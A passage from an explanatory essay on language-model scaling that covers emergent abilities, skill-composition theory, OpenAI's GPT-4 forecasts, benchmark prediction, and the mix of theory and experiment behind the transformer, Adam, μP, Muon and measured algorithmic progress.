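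If the text sets the exponent, a hundred times as much data should leave about 50% of the excess loss in one language and 6% in the other, at least when the network is trained on the data in repeated passes. If the exponent is fixed at 1/3, the same increase should leave about 22% in both languages after a single pass, and only the starting level should differ. Varying the number of training steps on a fixed text would show whether too little text or too little training was limiting the network.

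A further test would be to train a different network on the same language. Liu and colleagues expect the loss to fall at a different rate if a model chooses each token through a series of small decisions instead of picking from the whole vocabulary at once. The theory based on text gives the same exponent for both designs, as long as both learn quickly within the context they can use.

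## From lower loss to useful abilities

A theory that gave the exact exponent for a text would still not establish the fifth claim, that lower loss brings useful abilities. The usual argument for this claim is that predicting text well requires modelling whatever produced the text. For example, the characters that follow "37 × 48 =" depend on multiplication. A model that has only memorized common products will fail on rare ones, so only a model that can multiply will predict them all.

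The argument comes from compression. In a file that lists a million products of four-digit numbers, the answers take about three megabytes to store, but a program of a few lines can calculate them from the questions. The best compressor is therefore one that has learned the rule for multiplication. Solomonoff's universal predictor extends this to any regularity by favouring short programs. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that built GPT-4.5 thought of pretraining in these terms.

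*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) applies the argument to a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People know at once that "they" means the councilmen. If a model assigns equal probability to both answers when asked who feared violence, its loss on the answer is log 2, about 0.69 nats. All of that is excess loss, because a person would be certain. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model cannot get close to the entropy rate without learning to interpret them.

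But the argument does not determine which abilities appear at which loss. If such a pronoun affects one token in a thousand, learning to interpret it perfectly lowers the average loss by only 0.0007 nats, and a model could get the same reduction by learning to spell more surnames. By the corrected fit to DeepMind's data, Chinchilla's excess loss was about 0.16 nats per token, so interpreting these pronouns would account for less than half a percent of it.

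A general inequality gives only a weak guarantee. If the excess loss at some position is ε nats, the model's probability for any yes-or-no fact about the next token is off by at most √(ε/2). For an excess of 0.16 nats, this bound is 28 percentage points. Lowering the bound to one point would take an excess of 0.0002 nats.

### What GPT-3 could do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 tasks in plain text, without changing any of its parameters. In zero-shot tests, the prompt contained only an instruction. One-shot tests added one worked example, and few-shot tests usually added 10 to 100. The model then continued the text. They called this in-context learning.

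| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76% | 73% | 86% |
| Trivia questions | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21 | 34 | 39 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8% | 45% | 67% |

About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, and nobody had trained it specifically to translate. Given examples in its prompt, it still translated French into English better than the best specialized system its developers could find, though they doubted that this system was state of the art.

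GPT-3's arithmetic improved more abruptly with size. In few-shot tests, it got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about 25% of four-digit ones. The next smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only half the time and other kinds less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 can have memorized few of its correct answers, because only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training text. It also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating, though imperfectly.

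Brown and colleagues expected a larger model to perform better, but they did not calculate in advance which tasks GPT-3 would perform or how well. Each earlier increase in model size had brought better results, and loss, which correlated with performance on many tasks, had followed a smooth trend. They therefore considered it "plausible" that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale, and they trained GPT-3 to test this.

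Others expected less from the same trends. Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling a model's size added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and argued that continuing to add hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then beat the previous best score on LAMBADA by 8 points without examples in the prompt and by 18 points with them.

### Sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's arithmetic. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On their graphs, performance stays close to chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance.

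| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 family | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Benefiting from written-out steps in word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

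The last row shows how wrong an extrapolation could be. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on this task, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM succeeded once it was large enough, without a major change of design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), traced many of the jumps to how researchers score answers. Suppose a task, such as a long sum, has only one correct answer, ten tokens long, and the loss on each token halves whenever the network grows tenfold. If the loss is L nats, the model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L). If errors on different tokens are independent, it gets all ten right with probability e^(−10L).

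| Parameters | Loss per token | Tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start. But if a tester asks 100 questions and accepts only perfect answers, the two smallest models will probably get none right, the next about two, and the largest 61. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although nothing sudden has happened inside the networks.

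Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they counted the wrong tokens in four-digit additions instead of the perfect sums, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the small models got some sums exactly right. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the claims relied on two all-or-nothing scores, which gave credit only if the answer matched the right one exactly or if the model's top choice in a multiple-choice question was correct.

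Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even while the usual scores stayed near the level of guessing. But they did not think the scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks.

Later experiments support them in some cases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scores two sets of exam questions by the probability the model gives to the right answer, which can change gradually. Performance still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that differ only in their random starting numbers. On long additions, their scores fell into two groups, even with a continuous measure of error. A small change in scale could therefore move a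 single network from one group to the other, while the average over many networks changed gradually. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, their explanation does not show how to forecast abilities from the average loss over all text. The calculation for the ten-token answer uses the loss on that particular task, which cannot be read off the average. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program that is 90% right may not run. It also suggests that researchers may find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump.

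### Skills and their combinations

Arora and Goyal tried to derive the growth of abilities from the scaling laws. In their theory, language involves a large set of skills, such as interpreting pronouns or understanding cause and effect, and each passage of text requires k of them. They represent this as a graph that links each passage to the skills it requires. A model's competence at a skill is the share of the passages linked to that skill on which it answers multiple-choice questions correctly. A model can therefore be partly competent at a skill, whereas a network either has or lacks each of the quanta in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

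To connect loss to skills, Arora and Goyal assume that a model's loss on the questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text. They also assume that each passage draws its skills at random, which keeps mistakes from concentrating in too many skills. Suppose each passage requires eight skills and 10% of passages contain a mistake. By their formula, at least 80% of the skills have mistakes in at most about 31% of their passages, wherever the mistakes fall. If 5% of passages contain a mistake, the limit drops to about 17%.

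To extend the result to pairs of skills, they join the passages two at a time. If 5% of the original passages contain a mistake, at most 10% of the joined ones do. Each joined passage requires 16 skills, which make eight pairs. The formula therefore gives the same 31% limit for pairs as it did for single skills. Halving the excess loss gives pairs of skills the guarantee that single skills had at the old loss.

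DeepMind's 2022 formula implies that the excess loss roughly halves when the parameters and the training text both grow tenfold. So after one such scale-up, a model is as competent at pairs of skills as it was at single skills before, and after a second, it is that competent at groups of four. Each step takes a hundred times as much compute because both quantities grow tenfold. With the corrected exponents of 2024, growing each about sevenfold would be enough to halve the excess loss.

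Arora and Goyal's theory implies that a model can be good at combinations of skills it has never seen. In their example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills. A correspondingly larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at the majority of eight-skill combinations. There are about 10³² of these, counting different orders separately, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

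This conclusion depends heavily on the scaling law that the theory assumes. The law describes loss on new text, and most new passages combine skills in new ways. A low loss on them therefore already implies that the model can handle new combinations, at least if the loss measures understanding. The theory translates a measured law into a statement about skills, but it does not explain why networks generalize so well.

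The link between loss and understanding is also doubtful, because a model can lower its excess loss by learning names, spelling or style. Real texts also do not mix skills at random, since a physics problem mostly requires physics skills. Arora and Goyal allow for separate groups of texts, such as science or computer code, but then the theory cannot predict how quickly the loss falls within each group. The theory also guarantees competence at most skills, but not all, and does not identify which, so a developer could not have used it to forecast when a model would learn to program.

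### Testing combinations of skills

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger models combine more skills. They chose 101 language skills that Wikipedia describes, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A model had to illustrate k random skills in at most k − 1 sentences about a random topic. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples by hand. The table gives the share of tasks on which the best of three attempts earned full marks.

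| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

Stronger models generally combined more skills, as the theory predicts, but the results give little support for the rate it predicts. If the doubling rule applied directly, the largest LLaMA model would do as well with four skills as the smallest does with two, but the largest scored 0% with four and the smallest scored 5% with two. This is not a strict test, because the three LLaMA models shared the same training text and differed only in size, and because writing a passage is harder than answering questions about one. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, so its results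 cannot be used to test the rate either.

The grading is another weakness. LLaMA-2 70B gave itself full marks on 90% of the two-skill tasks, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 28%. Human graders also disagreed widely with one another.

Yu and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 could have copied a combination of skills from its training text. After they excluded the most common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill outright, GPT-4 still succeeded on 12% of the five-skill tasks and 8% of the six-skill tasks. They used the frequencies of skills and topics in a large public collection of text to calculate that at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones should occur there. So at least some of GPT-4's successes were probably new combinations. But the estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which they checked only for pairs, and GPT-4's training text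 is secret.

A model can also gain this ability through further training on examples. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2 13B a little further on about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4, each of which combined one to three skills. The model's success rate at combining three skills that were not in these texts rose from 4% to 37%. It also got better at combining four skills, although none of the texts combined more than three. Zhao and colleagues note that this is beyond the scope of Arora and Goyal's theory. The experiment also shows that size determines ability only loosely, since the number of parameters did not change.

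### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI made numerical forecasts of both loss and ability before it had finished training GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained smaller models in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to their loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. Here c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and b is negative. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it proved very accurate.

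To forecast ability, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model has to write short functions that pass automatic tests. Models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute suggested that

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and α and k are positive constants. This resembles the ten-token example, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate is simply ten times the loss per token. A power law for the loss then gives a power law for this logarithm too, even though the success rate itself seems to jump.

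OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to measure a pass rate. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The report shows that the prediction for the third-easiest group was accurate and describes the other predictions as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

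These forecasts were impressive, but they were extrapolations. Every constant came from experiments, and OpenAI offered no theory of why the pass rate should follow this formula. The method also works only if small models already solve the problems occasionally. The report includes no such forecasts for GPT-4's best-known results, such as a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. It also describes a task on which performance had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

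### How well benchmark scores can be forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests have been surprisingly hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models put on the wrong options. Suppose a smaller model puts 30% on the right answer and a larger one puts 40% on it. The larger model will still be wrong if it puts 45% on another option. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

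*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) analyzes results from two earlier projects and finds that performance on most tasks followed no predictable law. Some scores rose and then fell, some showed no trend, and others jumped. A law that held in one setting could also fail when the training text or the text used to measure loss changed. The paper acknowledges that better measurement methods might overcome these problems.

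Part of the trouble may come from the usual two-stage method, in which forecasters use compute to predict a smooth quantity, such as the loss or the probability of the right answer, and then use that quantity to predict the score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead fits a formula that predicts accuracy directly from training compute, and reports that it describes benchmark scores well. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for differences between model families, which may reach different scores with the same compute.

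*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that forecasts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its accuracy forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked for model families and tasks outside its training data. The losses on individual tokens contain information that the average loss hides, which fits the pronoun example, where learning a whole skill hardly changes the average.

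All these methods need an existing test and scores on it from existing models, so they cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought of testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes releasing a model and watching how people use it as one of the best ways to discover new abilities.

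## How much progress came from trial and error

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss because it had trained smaller models in the same way. A scaling law assumes a fixed network design, training algorithm and choice of text. All three have changed a great deal since 2012, and the changes affected how far a developer could reduce loss with the same compute. How much theory contributed to the gains therefore also depends on how people found these methods.

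### The transformer

Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, so they made poor use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention, which lets a network draw directly on any word in the sentence. The Google group removed the word-by-word processing and kept attention. Their largest model beat the best earlier results in English-to-German translation by more than 2 BLEU points after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

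"Attention Is All You Need" contains one small derivation, about the scores used to calculate attention. The network turns each token into a query and a key, which are lists of d numbers. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights for combining information from the tokens. If the numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so a typical score is about √d in size. With d = 64, one token might score 8 and another −8, and the softmax would give the first about nine million times the weight of the second. Training can hardly adjust weights that extreme. Dividing every score by √d reduces the ratio to about seven.

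"Attention Is All You Need" settled most of its other design choices by experiment. Eight sets of attention weights per layer scored 0.9 BLEU points higher than one, and also scored higher than 32. A footnote credits one author with testing "countless model variants". The paper does not predict what would happen if the network were made a thousand times larger.

Later improvements to the design often came with even less theory. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer tried several new formulas for the layers between the attention steps, and many later models used one of them. Shazeer did not explain why they worked, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

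### Residual connections and normalization

Transformers can have a hundred layers because of a method from image recognition. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft noticed that a network with 56 layers made more errors on its own training images than one with 20. This was puzzling because the deeper network could have done equally well if 20 of its layers had matched the shallower network and the other 36 had passed their input on unchanged, but training did not find weights that did this.

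Kaiming He and colleagues therefore changed what each block of layers calculates, from F(x) to x + F(x). With this residual connection, a block can pass its input on unchanged by learning to make F zero, which is easy. The table gives their networks' error rates on ImageNet photographs.

| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 28.5% |
| With residual connections | 27.9% | 25.0% |

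The argument about copying is a simple theory that led directly to the design, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary networks failed. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients, in which the learning signal fades on its way back through the layers, were an unlikely cause, and they left the question for future work. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and Tengyu Ma proved that residual networks made only of linear layers have no bad local optima where training could get stuck. Their proof is a partial explanation because real networks are not linear.

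A method can succeed even when its inventors explain it wrongly, as happened with batch normalization. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced it in 2015 to rescale the inputs to each layer to a standard mean and variance. It let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. They believed it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable while the earlier layers changed. Three years later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made the distributions unstable again by adding random shifts after the normalization, and the network still trained about as well. They proved, for simplified cases, that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change.

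The original 2017 transformer applied layer normalization after each block, and developers had to raise the learning rate slowly at the start of training. OpenAI moved the normalization to the start of each block for GPT-2 in 2019. A year after that change, Ruibin Xiong and colleagues explained the need for a slow start by calculating that the original position makes the gradients near the output too large when training begins.

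### Adam and the error in its proof

Most language models have been trained with Adam or a close variant, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and another, v, of its square. It then changes the parameter by

−η m/√v,

where η is the learning rate. Dividing by √v gives parameters with small gradients steps of about the same size as those with large ones.

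The idea of dividing each step by the size of past gradients came from theory. John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer derived it in 2011 for AdaGrad, a method with a proven guarantee for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. AdaGrad adds up all past squared gradients, so its steps keep shrinking. In a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton proposed using a running average instead, so that older gradients count for less. Kingma and Ba combined this with an average of the gradient itself to make Adam, and offered a proof that it converges on convex problems.

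In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that the proof that Adam converges was wrong. The proof assumed that the effective step size never grows, but it can grow when v is a running average. Their counterexample has one parameter x between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss is 3 on every third step and −1 on the two steps in between. The average slope is positive, so the best value of x is −1. Suppose v gives a weight of 0.9 to the newest squared gradient and m is the newest gradient. On the step with slope 3, √v is about 2.9, so x moves down by 1.05η. The other two steps move it up by 0.76η and 0.97η. Over each three steps, Adam therefore moves x up, until it reaches 1, the worst possible value.

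Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version, but most developers kept using the original. They usually give the newest squared gradient a weight between 0.001 and 0.05, so v averages over many steps and √v hardly changes from one step to the next. With these settings, x in the example moves the right way. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved that the original Adam converges, at least to the neighbourhood of a solution, if v averages over enough steps for the problem. Developers had found the working range by experiment years earlier.

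### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of the network's many parallel parts, called experts, so the number of parameters can grow without a matching increase in compute. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues derived the original version in 1991 from a statistical model in which each expert explains part of the data. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues used the idea to build a language model with up to 137 billion parameters. They found that the network tended to send all tokens to the same few experts, so they added a penalty for uneven use.

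Noam Shazeer and colleagues also conjectured that each token must go to at least two experts, because the network could not otherwise learn which expert to choose. In 2021 William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer sent each token to only one expert and found that it worked. Their Switch Transformer matched the quality of a comparable ordinary model in as little as one-seventh of the training time. In 2022 Zixiang Chen and colleagues proved that a mixture of experts can learn certain clustered data that no single expert can. The proof gives a reason why experts specialize, but it doesn't establish how many experts a language model should have.

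### Choosing the training text

Developers have mostly chosen training text by judgement and then tested their choices by training models on it. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages whose links had received at least three votes on Reddit. In 2019 Google researchers filtered web text with rules of thumb, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark.

A more recent example is FineWeb-Edu, which Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face released in 2024. They asked a language model to rate several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Training a model on the filtered text instead of the unfiltered text raised its score from 33% to 37% on the MMLU exam and from 46% to 57% on a set of science questions. The researchers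 chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best results overall.

Theory has had some influence on data selection. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues used the statistical mechanics of perceptrons to study the effect of discarding the least useful training examples. They calculated that ideal selection could make error fall faster than any power law. They also derived a rule that developers should keep the hardest examples when data are plentiful and the easiest when data are scarce. Experiments on images supported the rule. But the calculation assumes a good measure of difficulty, and developers still have to find one for web text by experiment.

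### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a method for such training in January 2025. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

The mathematics is old. If a model gives answer y with probability p(y) and receives reward r(y), the average reward is Σ p(y) r(y). Its gradient is

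Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y),

which developers can estimate from sampled answers without knowing how the checker works. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992. But the formula doesn't say whether a language model will discover useful reasoning. If none of its sampled answers is right, it learns nothing.

DeepSeek found that a good enough pretrained model discovers it. The company rewarded its model only for correct answers and for following a prescribed format, and the share of problems the model solved on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's answers also grew much longer. DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods, grading each step of the reasoning and searching a tree of possible steps, and reported that neither had worked well.

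By then, theorists had explained why writing out steps could help. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only a limited class of problems, because its number of layers is fixed. If it can write enough intermediate tokens first, it can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof came after experiments on written-out steps but before o1. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that reinforcement learning will find them.

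In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues also used theory to find a fault in DeepSeek's formula. The formula divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so it penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Some of the growth in answer length may therefore have come from the formula and not from better reasoning.

### Tuning a small network for a large one

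Theory guided the choice of training settings more clearly. The best learning rate usually changes with model size, and a developer can't afford to train a very large model many times to find it. Greg Yang and Edward Hu solved much of this problem with maximal update parametrization, or μP.

A unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Starting weights of size 1/√n keep it steady. During training, Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate η, and for the current input all the changes push the sum in the same direction, so it changes by about ηn. A learning rate that suits a width of n = 256 would change the sum 16 times as much at n = 4,096. To keep the change the same, η must shrink as 1/n.

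μP applies such rules to every layer, so that each learns as fast as it can without the changes growing with width. It also replaces the √d in attention with d. The 2017 derivation assumed that queries and keys are independent, but training aligns them, and their dot product then grows in proportion to d.

Yang and Hu found these rules, known as μP, in 2020 by classifying how a network can behave as its width becomes infinite. Under μP, features in every layer keep changing during training, unlike in the kernel limit of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, where they stay fixed. The theory implied that the best learning rate should stay roughly the same for all large widths, so a developer could find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

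In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tuned a network of 40 million parameters and used its settings for a GPT-3-style model of 6.7 billion. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. The new model beat OpenAI's published model of the same size and did about as well as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain may have come from encoding token positions differently.

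This is a real prediction, derived before the experiment and useful in practice. But it covers only width, and the group relied on experiments for transfer across depth, batch size and training length. In 2024, Katie Everett and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained tens of thousands of models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and found that other parametrizations can transfer settings too. A standard one did better than μP when they chose a suitable learning-rate rule for each layer. They traced the difference to assumptions about how closely the weights and inputs align during training, and they measured that alignment.

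### Batch size

Developers also have to choose a batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Larger batches let developers use more chips at once, but batches above a certain size waste compute. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI calculated that size.

Let G be the gradient averaged over all the data, and let S be the total variance of the gradients of single examples. A batch of B examples estimates G with a variance of S/B. If we approximate the loss by a quadratic function and choose the best step size, one update lowers the loss by

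ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + R/B), with R ≈ S/|G|².

Here ΔL_max is the improvement from a perfect gradient, and R is the gradient noise scale. If R is a million tokens, a batch of 100,000 tokens gives 9% of the possible improvement per update, a million gives 50%, and ten million gives 91%. Going from one million to ten million takes ten times the compute per update for less than twice the progress.

R can be measured early in a training run, so the formula predicts a useful batch size without a search. The group tested it on tasks from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2. The best batch sizes for these tasks differed by many orders of magnitude, and the noise scale roughly predicted them. OpenAI used it to help choose the batch size for GPT-3. The simple formula for R assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions, which is false for real networks, so the group needed the experiments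 to show that the formula was good enough.

### From Shampoo to Muon

Some newer training algorithms also started from theory. AdaGrad has a stronger version that takes account of how the gradients of different parameters vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this would require a table of 10¹² numbers. In 2018 Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer replaced the table with two much smaller ones, one for the rows of the weight matrix and one for the columns. Their algorithm, Shampoo, changes the weights by

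−η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4),

where G is the gradient matrix, L is the sum of all past GGᵀ, and R is the sum of all past GᵀG. They proved a guarantee for convex problems. A version of Shampoo won a public competition for training algorithms in 2024, running 28% faster than the baseline.

If L and R include only the current gradient, the formula becomes simpler. The gradient, like any matrix, can be written as G = UDVᵀ, where U and V only rotate and D stretches. The powers of L and R then cancel D, leaving UVᵀ, which changes the weights by the same amount in every direction that the gradient contains. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out in 2024 and showed that the update gives the steepest descent when there is a limit on how much it can stretch any input.

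Keller Jordan and colleagues turned this into Muon later that year. They approximated UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, using a formula they had adjusted for speed. It never quite reaches UVᵀ, but experiments showed that this did no harm. They developed Muon in a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, where it cut the time by about a quarter. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot made two further changes that experiments had shown to be necessary at scale, and reported that Muon then reached the same loss as Adam with about half the compute. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford measured a smaller benefit the same year. Compared with a carefully tuned Adam, the best new algorithms were 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

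### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, told the field's largest conference that "machine learning has become alchemy". Rahimi had helped develop random features, the subject of much scaling theory. He complained that researchers relied on methods nobody understood, such as batch normalization, whose official explanation had no theorem behind it. Experiments by Santurkar and colleagues soon justified this complaint.

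Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. The telescope, for example, came before the theory of optics. He added that the demand for theory had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked. This is a participant's recollection, but it is more direct evidence about whether theory delayed progress than most surviving evidence about the theorems of the 1980s and 1990s.

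Theorists can answer that the experimenters were using older mathematics. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proved that a method using noisy measurements can converge on the right answer, which is the basis of training on small batches. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter showed mathematically why learning signals vanish or explode over many steps. The LSTM was designed to prevent this by carrying information forward unchanged, and residual connections do something similar across layers. Adam, mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning all build on earlier methods that were derived mathematically.

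Progress came from both theory and trial and error. Mathematics narrowed the options, and developers used experiments to choose among the rest. For example, the √d in attention came from a derivation, but the decision to remove recurrence, the part of the network that processed text word by word, did not. The theory of μP and the noise scale is a stronger case for mathematics because it gave developers numbers they could use before a large run. It saves compute when training a given design, but it would not have led anyone to try the transformer.

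### Dividing the gains between compute and methods

Several groups have estimated how much of the progress came from better methods, usually by measuring how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years. The paper stresses that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so neither can be ignored.

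For language, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, fitted a scaling law, with added terms for the year, to published results from 2012 to 2023. By this estimate, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient over the period, improving by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Compute grew even more, to roughly 10 million times its starting level. In the fit, changes in the scaling exponents accounted for almost none of the progress.

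In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer. Most changes, including better normalization and Adam, improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Starting from an LSTM, they got a factor of 21.7 by multiplying the separate gains, but only 7.9 by making all the changes together. Even with other improvements from the literature, the total at small scale stayed below 100.

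They then compared LSTMs with transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the loss fell, from a factor of 7.9 to 29 within the range they tested. Extending the curves to larger budgets gave a total gain of 3,360 by 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 to the 2022 division of compute | 3.7 times | 16% |
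| Everything else | about 2.6 times | 12% |

These figures rest on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. If they are right, they complicate theories in which the text alone sets the exponent, because LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text improved at different rates. Cagnetta and colleagues could answer that LSTMs learn too slowly for the text to be what limits their improvement.

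When a method's gain depends on scale, it is also hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic progress to the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain. The usual model is C = A·T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so researchers calculate A as C/T. But suppose good algorithms help only with enough compute, so that C = min(A, T)·T. With A fixed at 100, raising T from 10 to 100 raises C/T from 10 to 100. The algorithms appear to have improved tenfold, although nobody has changed them. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that growing compute accounts for much of the measured progress in this way.

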